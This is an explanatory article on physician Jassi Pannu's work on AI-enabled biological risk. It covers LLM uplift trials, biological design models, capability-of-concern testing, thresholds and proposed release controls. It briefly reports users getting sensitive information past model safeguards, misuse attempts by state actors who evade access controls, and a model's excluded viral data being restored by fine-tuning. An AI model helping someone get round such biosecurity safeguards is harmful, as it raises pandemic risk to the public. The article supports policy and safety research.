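# Jassi Pannu on AI-enabled biological risk: which capabilities to test, which models and data to control

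## Who is Jassi Pannu, and which AI risks concern her?

Jaspreet (Jassi) Pannu is a physician who works on biosecurity, the effort to keep dangerous organisms from causing mass harm through an attack or a laboratory accident. She studies how artificial intelligence affects these risks. AI systems help biologists predict the shapes of proteins, design new ones and plan experiments, and some of these capabilities could also help someone who wants to start a pandemic. Pannu thinks most of this technology needs no special oversight, but she argues that a small part of it needs far more than it gets.

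According to her staff profile, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu earned a biology degree at McGill University and then spent a decade at Stanford, where she took her medical degree, trained in internal medicine and completed a health policy fellowship. She treated patients in California and Uganda during the COVID-19 pandemic, and she also worked on AI diagnostic tools at Google. She joined Johns Hopkins in 2025 and is an assistant professor there. In 2026 she also became Director of Frontier Safety at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. *Biosecurity in an Age of AI* (2026), the notice for a talk she gave at CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, describes Biohub as a philanthropic research organisation focused on AI for biology. Biohub's *Jassi Pannu* includes the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies set up, among the organisations she has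 advised.

Pannu works in the field she wants overseen and is a co-author of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA sequences. She has received consulting fees from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and research funding from it and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long interest in pandemic risk. Her view that only a narrow set of models needs oversight would suit organisations that build the rest. But the rules she proposes would apply to models much like Evo 2, and few people in biosecurity have helped build such a model.

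### More attackers, or worse attacks

In her written testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) distinguished two risks that public debate tends to treat as one.

One risk comes from large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots, and from agents, which are LLMs that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. An LLM can explain biology to a novice. The field calls this help "uplift", meaning what the model adds beyond what the person could do with a search engine and other existing tools. Uplift is mostly good, as when a model tutors a student, but a small portion of it could help a terrorist group plan an attack, increasing the number of people able to attempt one.

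The other risk comes from biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences or protein structures and give experts abilities that no expert had before. Those used for design are also called biological design tools. Pannu told Congress that a model able to design a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy might also help design one that escapes vaccine immunity. The number of attackers may stay the same, but the worst possible attack gets worse, which she and others call "raising the ceiling of harm".

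Sandbrink (2023) drew this distinction two years before Pannu, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, using a two-by-two grid. With neither LLMs nor design tools, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm. LLMs alone give more people access to existing capabilities. Design tools alone raise the maximum possible harm, but only for the few who can use them. With both, many more people can cause that greater harm. Sandbrink acknowledged that much of this was speculative at the time and called for controlled studies of uplift to test it.

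Pannu calls the biological models relatively neglected, and in late 2025 that seemed right. The leading LLM companies test their models for uplift, train them to refuse weapons-related questions and can report the results to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, though no federal law requires them to do so. Biological models had nothing comparable. Their developers often publish the model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, which lets anyone run and alter it. According to Pannu, developers often skip even basic safety assessments, and researchers have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous or how to test for them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites a count of 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years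 combined. Most of them are presumably harmless, so Pannu asked Congress to have CAISI identify the few that are not.

The two risks are already becoming harder to separate. Using a biological model well has generally required training in computational biology, but agents that write code can do some of that work for people without it. In *Bioinfohazards*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu said the separation between types of model "will collapse over time". Developers want a loop in which an agent designs an experiment, robots run it, and the results go back into a biological model that informs the next experiment. Asked when a single model might handle both language and proteins, she tentatively suggested five to fifteen years, partly because the data has to come from physical experiments, which depend on better robots. Remotely operated laboratories still need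 a person to carry samples between benches.

Agents also still choose experiments badly. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked each to commit to a next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents read earlier results well but rarely picked the right next experiment. This weakness does not look like a durable safety barrier, because a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the knowledge.

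### Why she worries about small groups more than states

Pannu is concerned with high-consequence risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public, above all from agents that spread from host to host. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, she argued that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a government because nobody can aim it. A state that wanted to spare its own population would first have to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone, which other countries would probably notice. That leaves terrorist groups, smaller extremist groups, and perhaps individuals acting alone, who are, in her words, "not motivated by rationality." She added that threats of punishment do little to deter them.

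This fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument. She most fears the actors who are least able to operate a specialised biological model, and she thinks those best able to operate one are the least likely to want a pandemic. She has partly addressed this problem. Asked about far-fetched misuses of biology models, she said that analysts have to ask how direct the path to harm is, how bad the outcome would be, and what sort of actor would choose that path over a weapon they already have. A path that takes several models and a team of specialists suits only a state, and a state has other weapons. So for lone actors, the raised ceiling matters mainly once reaching it takes less expertise. Much of her case therefore depends on agents and general-purpose biological models that do more of the work themselves.

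Others are less willing to discount the risk from states. Sandbrink argued that governments have avoided biological weapons partly because the weapons are unpredictable, and that design tools could make them more attractive by making them more predictable and easier to target. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had disrupted five cases of possible biological misuse since the previous December. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that in two of the cases researchers had sought Claude's help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in the laboratory to study it. Anthropic did not interpret the cases as a sign of imminent attack, but it linked them to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

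That is a problem for the view that states are a side issue, though a smaller one than it first seems. A government laboratory can enhance a virus with no plan to release it, and Anthropic conceded that intent is hard to judge from the outside. But Pannu's definition of the risk includes accidents, and a virus that leaks from a state programme spreads just as well as one released deliberately. Her argument covers the deliberate use of a pandemic virus, but not targeted weapons or careless research, and the September cases bear mainly on those. Security specialists seem to worry about both states and less-skilled actors. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 of them, which Bettelheim and Owens also reported, the chief concern was that AI lowers the barrier for both groups.

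### What the LLM studies found

The early evidence on uplift was thin. In 2023, Soice and colleagues gave students without scientific training an hour with several chatbots. The students came away with four candidate pandemic pathogens and leads on how someone might obtain them. The result drew wide attention, but as Sandbrink pointed out, no comparison group tried the same task with an ordinary internet search, so the exercise could not measure uplift. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a policy research institute, had small teams play attackers and draw up plans, some with an LLM and some with the internet alone. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

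In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) drew on this record to make a sceptical case about whether AI increases biological risk. They argued that such a claim needs a sound account of how an AI system would increase the risk and a robust way to test that account, and that the literature had neither. They called the existing studies "nascent" and often speculative, and concluded that neither the LLMs nor the biological tools available then posed an immediate risk. Finding information is one step among many, and an attacker still has to do the laboratory work. Their verdict was fair for the studies of 2023 and 2024, but both the models and the studies have improved a lot since then.

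The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about troubleshooting lab work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. Pannu cited the test in her December 2025 testimony to Congress, but some of the other benchmark results she cited are now out of date. She said that reasoning models did not yet outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools.

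A model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a beginner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices solve computer-based biology problems. They gave some of their 57 novices access to several LLMs and the rest only the internet. The tasks came from eight collections relevant to biosecurity, and the longest lasted up to 13 hours. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four collections with an expert baseline, they beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no LLM. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

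None of that involved laboratory work. The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised controlled trial by the research group Active Site. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said they ran the trial because of the 94% result, since nobody knew whether such scores predicted performance in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the team had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus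 from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which participants had used LLMs.

| | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate the team assumed when it planned the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

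Four people finished in one group and five in the other, so LLMs made no detectable difference on the main measure. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a real effect. The team calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with LLMs were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues call this a modest benefit, which seems right for those models and those users.

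Estimating risk from such a figure requires another uncertain inference. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about double. The top of the 2025 trial's range was roughly half that uplift.

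One explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing and watching. Sandbrink had predicted in 2023 that chatbots would help least with muscle memory and more with unwritten tweaks that somebody could put into words. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial rated YouTube above any single LLM. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts for the research group SecureBio and for RAND, and found that the LLMs also often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. This affects how long the trial's result can reassure anyone, because developers have good reasons to fix bad advice and are already doing so, while better text does not remove the need for muscle memory. For example, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab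 science* in November 2026, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data, with the stated aim of making models reliable laboratory assistants. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be more useful than further debate about the original result.

### What biological models can do

No equivalent trial exists for biological models, and the evidence consists of expert assessments and demonstrations. The main assessment is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), in which a committee examined three possible misuses of increasing difficulty. The committee found that available tools could already design simple biomolecules such as toxins, though the harm from these would probably stay local. Tools might model particular features of an existing pathogen to make it more virulent, but poor data and the complexity of the biology limited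 them. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do it. A good design would still be hard to turn into a physical agent.

This supports Pannu's distinction but makes the danger seem less immediate. The committee agreed that designing a new virus would be the most serious capability AI could add, with consequences on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic, but it found, as Peppin and colleagues had, that the capability did not exist. Pannu later built on the finding about data when she proposed restricting a small set of pathogen data.

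Within months the third finding needed qualifying. In September 2025 King and colleagues reported that AI models had generated complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of these worked when the team made them in the laboratory. Pannu called it an important proof of concept. *Science* published the work in the late summer of 2026, and press reports described the first viruses designed by AI. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a pseudonymous writer with academic experience of bacteriophages, thinks that description overstates the result. The essay compares the model to one that has been trained on many copies of a famous long poem and, given the opening line, produces a slightly altered version. Such a model has learned the poem but is far from being able to write original poetry. If so, the Academies' committee was still right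 about design from scratch, and the experiment showed only that a model can write a working variation on a virus it has been trained on heavily. The writer would still like the research to stop.

AI may pose a risk even if it can only modify existing viruses. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, argues that AI cannot invent viruses "from whole cloth" but that current tools already let moderately skilled people change existing ones in ways that matter. He points to a related task, designing proteins that bind to a target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now do work that once needed a large one. The same progress benefits medicine, and a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that the information that helps an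 AI make a vaccine can also help make a weapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

Kaelber agrees with Pannu that specialised biological tools matter more here than chatbots, and doubts that slowing the big LLMs would do much to prevent a biological attack. But his figures give reason to doubt that these tools extend only what experts can do. If far more designs work at the first attempt, each success takes less skill and money, and biological models start to increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, an effect that Pannu's scheme assigns to LLMs.

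## Which biological capabilities of AI does she want tested first?

Biological models have too many capabilities to test them all for danger, so Pannu wants developers and governments to begin with those that could help start a pandemic. She led two papers that make essentially the same argument for this approach.

The first, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, June 2024), is a preprint that covers AI models of every kind. It reviews what 12 developers had made public about their biological testing by 15 March 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a detailed method and a threshold, a capability level fixed in advance that triggers a response. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft said they had done some testing but gave little detail. The other six had published nothing. The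 survey left out academic developers of biological models because none had shared a method.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published the successor, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2025. They dropped the survey and narrowed the argument to biological models. This was sensible because a few LLM companies were at least building tests by then, while developers of biological models had hardly started.

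They also toned the argument down. In the preprint, they called testing for every possible biological misuse "an infeasibly large challenge", but a year later they called it a significant one. They also cut a sentence that gave the underlying aim of testing as finding out whether a capability increases the number of bad actors who could cause high-consequence harm. That aim suits chatbots but fits badly with the later paper's subject, models that let experts do more harm than they otherwise could.

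### Borrowing from the rules for risky research

Pannu's starting point is that biologists have already spent decades on a version of this problem. They call it dual-use research of concern: legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety. US policy names the outcomes that should worry a reviewer. Pannu and colleagues took seven of them from the older version of that policy, which covers research that would:

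- make an agent or toxin more harmful
- weaken immunity or vaccines against it
- help it resist treatment or escape detection
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- change which hosts or tissues it affects
- make a population more susceptible to it
- recreate an extinct or eradicated agent

For each outcome, Pannu and colleagues listed "capabilities of concern", which are things an AI model might do to bring it about. One capability listed under the second outcome is designing virus variants that get past existing immunity. In the 2025 paper they judged this to be the only capability on their list that anyone had fully realised and validated. Even that seems generous, because the study they cite is about forecasting how viruses escape immunity, which is still some way from designing a virus that works.

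The list has a contentious history. In 2011 two university teams altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people, and the work became the best-known case of gain-of-function research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) recount in *Restricted Science* that the government's biosecurity advisory board first asked the journals to hold the papers and remove the methods, then reversed itself six months later. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the board had few options because, under a 1985 directive, fundamental research could only be published in full or classified. Classification made no sense for work already done in open laboratories. Journals have almost always published such papers.

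Pannu concludes from this, in her Cognitive Revolution interview, that somebody has to decide before the information gets out, because nobody can pull it back afterwards. Both papers therefore call for tests before a model's release. Early in 2022 she, Sandbrink and three others wrote a short piece for *Nature Protocols* called *Protocols and risks: when less is more*, which she later cited as an example of applying dual-use thinking to what scientists share.

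Pannu made her fuller argument about the laboratory rules that December in *Science*, in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022). US dual-use policy then covered 15 listed agents. She and her colleagues wanted reviewers to assess whether the expected result of any pathogen research could spread unchecked and make many people ill. They also wanted work on milder pathogens reviewed, because COVID-19 overwhelmed health systems even though it killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected.

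Some researchers disagreed with tighter rules, arguing that gain-of-function experiments help scientists understand pathogens and make vaccines, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022). Pannu has since answered that the research needed for vaccines, such as working out which viral protein matters, does not require making a virus more dangerous. That is a good answer about vaccines, but it leaves open what else scientists might learn from the experiments.

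The government moved towards her position. Its advisory board made new proposals in January 2023, which Zimmer and Mueller (2023) traced to a decade of argument over gain-of-function work, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. The policy's top tier, Category 2, covers research that could enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential enough to pose a significant threat to public health, whichever pathogen the researchers start with. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing AI models first for the capabilities that match Category 2. Executive Order 14292 had called for the policy's revision or replacement three days before their paper came out, but the list of worrying outcomes is older than the policy and does not depend on it.

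### Capabilities instead of pathogen lists

Pannu and colleagues think lists of dangerous pathogens work badly for testing AI models, although checking what a model can do with each listed pathogen would be simpler. Modern biotechnology moves parts of organisms around to create new traits, so the next dangerous agent may not be on any list. A list can also make people feel safer than they are, so that they stop watching for anything else. Pannu and colleagues cite a 2006 National Academies report that described predicting exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology as futile. They would still use lists to control who may hold or export the organisms themselves. Governments already keep such lists, which are easy to follow because an organism is either listed or it isn't.

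They reject tests built around attack scenarios on similar grounds. In the preprint, they argued that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and leaves out too much, such as laboratory accidents, which involve no planning. The question is also hard to apply to a model that processes DNA rather than English.

For a model that writes new genetic sequences, this seems right, because a list of known organisms doesn't help with an organism nobody has seen. The argument is weaker for designing the test itself, because a test of immune evasion has to use data on real viruses, and choosing those viruses means making a short list. Pannu's collaborators seem to accept this. *AI and biosecurity*, an August 2024 *Science* article by Pannu and colleagues, led by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield, calls for a regularly updated set of tests covering "existing and novel pathogen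 families". Tests therefore still need lists, which is fine as long as nobody assumes that a model that passes on the listed viruses would pass on all viruses.

A more serious worry is that officials wrote the categories for laboratory experiments, which have a stated aim that a reviewer can read. A general-purpose model has no single aim, and people will connect it to other tools that its developer never saw. Pannu and colleagues conceded in the preprint that the older categories probably would not capture new risks from combined AI tools. They left this admission out of the 2025 version, but should have kept it. Zakaria (2026) raises a similar objection in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from RAND's European arm, warning that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them and that benchmarks lag behind the tools.

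Her reply, also in the preprint, is that evaluators should treat each capability as one component in a stack and judge it by what it makes possible together with the others. The principle works, but hardly any procedure exists yet for applying it, because a developer that can test its own model has no obvious way to test every combination. Even *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum on agents that operate biological tools, describes the risks as preliminary in its subtitle.

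### Pandemics before poisons

Pannu wants the capabilities that could start a pandemic in people, animals or plants tested first. She and her colleagues argue that a toxin or a non-transmissible germ can kill many people but is "self-limited", whereas a pandemic keeps spreading after the first release. They acknowledge that this priority departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents.

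The same priority came up before either paper, at a meeting the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in Washington on 29 November 2023. The 51 participants included staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and officials from the White House and several US departments. British officials joined remotely, and Pannu attended from Stanford. They discussed which risks matter most, which models should face mandatory tests and who should be held responsible for failures. The center's account of the meeting, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), recommended that standards and legal requirements start with pandemic threats.

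The center published the takeaways as its own views, and the 51 participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks, so the takeaways don't establish that the participants agreed. The discussion was mostly about LLMs and other large general models and hardly touched on biological design tools. The meeting therefore shows that the pandemic-first rule was the center's position early on, but adds little evidence that the rule suits the models Pannu now applies it to.

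One argument against Pannu's order of testing is that it puts designing a virus from scratch, which the National Academies committee found AI could not yet do, ahead of designing simple toxins, which the committee found it could already do. People also ask AI for help with toxins. Kaelber notes that the misuse cases Anthropic disclosed involved requests to enhance pathogens or toxins.

Pannu gave part of the case for putting pandemic risks first in the Cognitive Revolution interview. Doctors can treat anthrax, which does not spread between people, with effective antibiotics, she said, whereas a new pandemic virus would arrive with no test, drug or vaccine. Her reasoning applies better to bacteria than to toxins. On its page *AIxBio*, her center, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes pandemic risks as harms that governance should address "at a minimum", which leaves room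 for other risks. All seven of the older categories mention toxins, and according to the 2025 paper every capability it lists deserves assessment, so toxins stay in scope but at a lower priority.

This order is defensible if testing effort is scarce, because one pandemic can do more damage than a long series of local attacks, and its low probability does not outweigh that difference. But most biological models currently get no safety test, so the capabilities ranked second could wait a long time for testing or never be tested.

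### From a capability to a safety measure

A category such as "weakens immunity" is too general to test, so Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators first turn it into a test that suits the type of model. This might be a bank of questions for an LLM, but it has to be a computational task for a biological model. Evaluators then set a threshold for how much capability is too much and tie it to a safety measure the developer has to take. The developer might remove data from training, make the finished model unlearn something, limit access to approved users, or submit to a government review of risks and benefits. Developers should announce these measures before they train the model, so that they cannot renegotiate them once they have an impressive product to release.

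Evo 2, the DNA model Pannu helped build, is an example of how a biological model can be tested. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. To check whether this had worked, they repurposed ProteinGym, a public benchmark for protein models, and compared Evo 2's performance on viral proteins with its performance on other proteins. Pannu said it did significantly worse on the viral ones. The paper mentions no threshold that Evo 2 had to stay under.

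Testing the most dangerous capabilities is itself a problem, because the only sure way to find out whether a designed virus works is to make it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested testing instead whether an AI-run robotic laboratory can make a benign pathogen from scratch without human help, and treating the result as a sign of what it could do with a dangerous one. The threshold might be the share of steps the system has fully automated.

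Suppose, hypothetically, that the process has 20 steps and regulators set the threshold at 80%. A system that can complete 12 steps on its own scores 60%, so its developer can release it as planned. The next version completes 17, scores 85% and triggers the safety measure, perhaps a rule that only vetted laboratories may use it. Nobody has to argue about whether the system seems dangerous, because the threshold and the safety measure were both made public beforehand.

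The share of steps automated is an unreliable measure, though. If a system has automated all 20 steps but each works only nine times in ten, it will score 100% but get through the whole sequence only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). A system at 60% might be more worrying if it has automated the hard steps and left only those that any technician can do. In the Active Site trial, for example, novices with LLMs did better at nearly every intermediate step but finished no more often than those without. Counting completed runs, or giving more weight to the steps that few people can do, would probably work better.

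Better scoring also won't show that a harmless proxy task tracks a dangerous one. Evaluators would have to measure both, and they use the proxy because they should not measure the dangerous one. Pannu and colleagues say that a good proxy should assess the capability accurately while keeping accident risk low, but they don't explain how to tell whether it is accurate. Researchers could at least check whether results on several benign organisms agree. If they don't, the proxy can't be relied on for anything more dangerous.

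### How much is too much?

Pannu knows from laboratory rules that vague standards cause problems. In a 2022 article, Pannu and colleagues called for careful review of any work "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen spread efficiently between people, but they admitted that scientists can't predict well how much an experiment will increase transmissibility. They also reported that institutions reviewed dual-use work inconsistently, and that researchers had reasons not to flag risks in their own projects. When a standard depends on what a reasonable person would anticipate, different institutions reach different conclusions.

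Testing a model avoids some of this uncertainty, because an evaluator can run the model and see what it does, while a review board has to guess what an experiment will produce. Pannu bases her case for standardised tests on this difference. She would also find it useful to learn that most models are harmless.

But the threshold can still be vague. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum found that every threshold the AI companies had set for biological risk used a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so developers have to judge for themselves when they have crossed it. Anthropic did use a number in early 2024. It would consult experts if its model made non-experts more than 25% more accurate on a set of weapons-related questions than they were with Google alone. Pannu and colleagues objected that the questions were private and seemed to be about weapons development instead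 of specific capabilities.

Their own paper calls for a "scientifically agreed-upon threshold of unacceptable risk" but gives no number and leaves others to agree on one. In the preprint, they had at least acknowledged that it is difficult to quantify how much acceleration is too much. The missing number is the biggest gap in the proposal, because the threshold determines when a test result leads to action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, also argues for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Choosing a trigger that would have stopped a particular model is much harder than agreeing that triggers should exist.

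### Which tests exist in 2026

Few tests exist yet for biological models, and most of those Pannu can cite come from developers checking their own work. Her two examples are Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3, whose developers withheld some viral data from training and then tested what the model had lost. These experiments are useful, but each team chose its own tasks and decided what counted as safe enough. When the 2025 paper came out, nobody had published an outside biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

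Outside testers have mostly worked on LLMs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as the group's flagship effort of that year and lists biological AI models among its plans for 2026. In discussions reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, international experts also made standardised and third-party evaluations a priority. Later in 2026, in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio was still urging governments to build basic systems that can detect a jump in biological capability before a release forces a decision.

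The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) advised the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to test models whose developers claim a capability of concern, among others. This criterion is easy to apply and would catch a model whose developers advertise what it can do with viruses, but it would miss one whose developers keep quiet or never check. Testers therefore also need other criteria, and the center proposed some.

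*We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that too few people run safety experiments on biological AI models. Its two writers are unsure how big the gap is. They think a single experiment might show there is no gap, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or it might need a new subfield.

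## What rules does she propose for releasing biological AI models?

Pannu wants a government agency to test a small class of biological AI models before release and to restrict any that prove dangerous. She proposed this as second author of the August 2024 *Science* article led by Doni Bloomfield.

Model developers had already made voluntary commitments in a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Its signatories, more than 150 by Pannu's count, promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Bloomfield and colleagues called this a crucial first step but doubted it would be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and few model developers know much about biosecurity. Society also doesn't rely on voluntary agreements to protect people in medical trials or contain live Ebola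 virus. A preliminary analysis in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) supports their doubts. Most developers of biological models published the weights, and the vast majority neither discussed nor applied any biosecurity safeguard.

Bloomfield and colleagues made their proposal early, conceding that existing models might not be able to contribute much to creating a pandemic pathogen. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) quoted the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who said that producing biological weapons remains "very complex, very complicated". Anita Cicero, one of Pannu's co-authors, replied that people should listen to what AI developers expect from the next generation of models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was probably right about the models of 2024, but laws take years to pass,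 so a government that waits for a dangerous model before writing rules will still be writing them after the model's weights are public.

### Which models would need a review

Most biological models would need no review. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that trying to control a large part of AI research would do more harm than good, so they proposed starting with two kinds of model. The first kind is trained with very large computing resources, such as 10^26 operations (individual calculations), on very large quantities of genetic sequences or protein structures. The second kind needs less computing but learns from especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

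That threshold is too high to cover the leading biological models. ESM3's largest version took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, according to *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025). Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, that took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. Neither model would qualify based on its training data either, because both teams left out viral sequences that worried them. The *Science* test would therefore have exempted the two models that Pannu uses as examples of good safety testing.

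Bloomfield and colleagues took 10^26 from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of very large models to report to the government. The order used that threshold for AI in general, but set one a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

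Pannu's center had by then moved to the lower figure. In its December 2024 advice to the US AI Safety Institute, it recommended scrutiny of any biological model whose developers claim a capability of concern, that was trained with more than 10^23 operations, or that was trained on highly sensitive data. These criteria would cover Evo 2. The center also advised officials to revisit the computing threshold regularly, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

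The larger figure doesn't work well for LLMs either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Biological models may be even harder to sort by size. The center warned that the most dangerous might be small models with a single particularly worrying capability.

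The test therefore depends mainly on the data criterion. It is closer to what makes a model dangerous, but a regulator can't easily tell from a finished model what data its developer trained it on. The center asked the institute to develop tools that could detect sensitive data in a training set. Until those tools exist, regulators have to trust what developers tell them about their data, which is the problem that mandatory rules were meant to solve.

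### What a review would involve

An independent evaluator would test the model before release, and a federal agency could then impose safety measures. Officials would begin with a "presumption toward openness", so the developer could publish as usual unless the results gave a reason not to. Otherwise, the agency might limit who can use the model, or require the developer to offer it only through an online interface that doesn't give users a copy. The center describes a range of such controls, from simple registration to strict identity checks and close monitoring of use. The agency would block a release entirely only if milder measures weren't enough.

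Pannu led a follow-up in *Nature* that November, *AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks*, which helps evaluators know what to look for. Experts in AI, computational biology, infectious disease, public health and biosecurity agreed on a short list of especially worrying capabilities, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted part of the list in its advice. Designing virus subtypes that evade immunity is an obvious choice. Using pathogen genomes to model how diseases spread is a more surprising one, because public health agencies do this routinely during outbreaks. An agency that restricted every model with a listed capability would restrict some of the tools it needs most, so the presumption of openness is important.

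The rules would apply regardless of who funded the model. US oversight of risky laboratory research mostly applies to federally funded work, but private companies have built some of the leading biological models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold series. Bloomfield and colleagues cited drug regulation as a precedent, because companies seeking drug approval must meet ethical standards in human trials even if they take no government money.

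As with published research, nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public, so testing has to happen before release. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left human viruses out of its training data too, and then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect people. They used a harmless family of viruses, but showed that someone else can easily undo a developer's precaution, and that doing so costs far less than training a new model. A developer who keeps the weights can add safeguards later or cut off a user. The center warned that once copies are public, even looking for gaps in a model's safeguards can backfire, because nobody can close the gaps and the findings may help an attacker.

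A review just before release comes after the developer has already spent the money. The center suggested that a panel could weigh risks and benefits before anyone funds the work, as institutions do for some pathogen research, and in May 2026 it published a paper on such "upstream" reviews. Hopkins, the center's policy adviser, also suggested assessing these models earlier in the talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*. Pannu asked Congress for methods to evaluate models before development and before release. But a panel can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to predict what the model will do. Pannu's own work on laboratory rules found that scientists are often bad at that kind of prediction.

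### The cost to open science

These rules would burden universities most, because academic groups build many of the models and rarely have staff to handle compliance. Hopkins acknowledged that critics might expect regulation to stifle useful research. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to limit the burden with a narrow scope, automated tests and enough funding for quick reviews. The center added that outside testers could do the testing and that research grants could pay for it.

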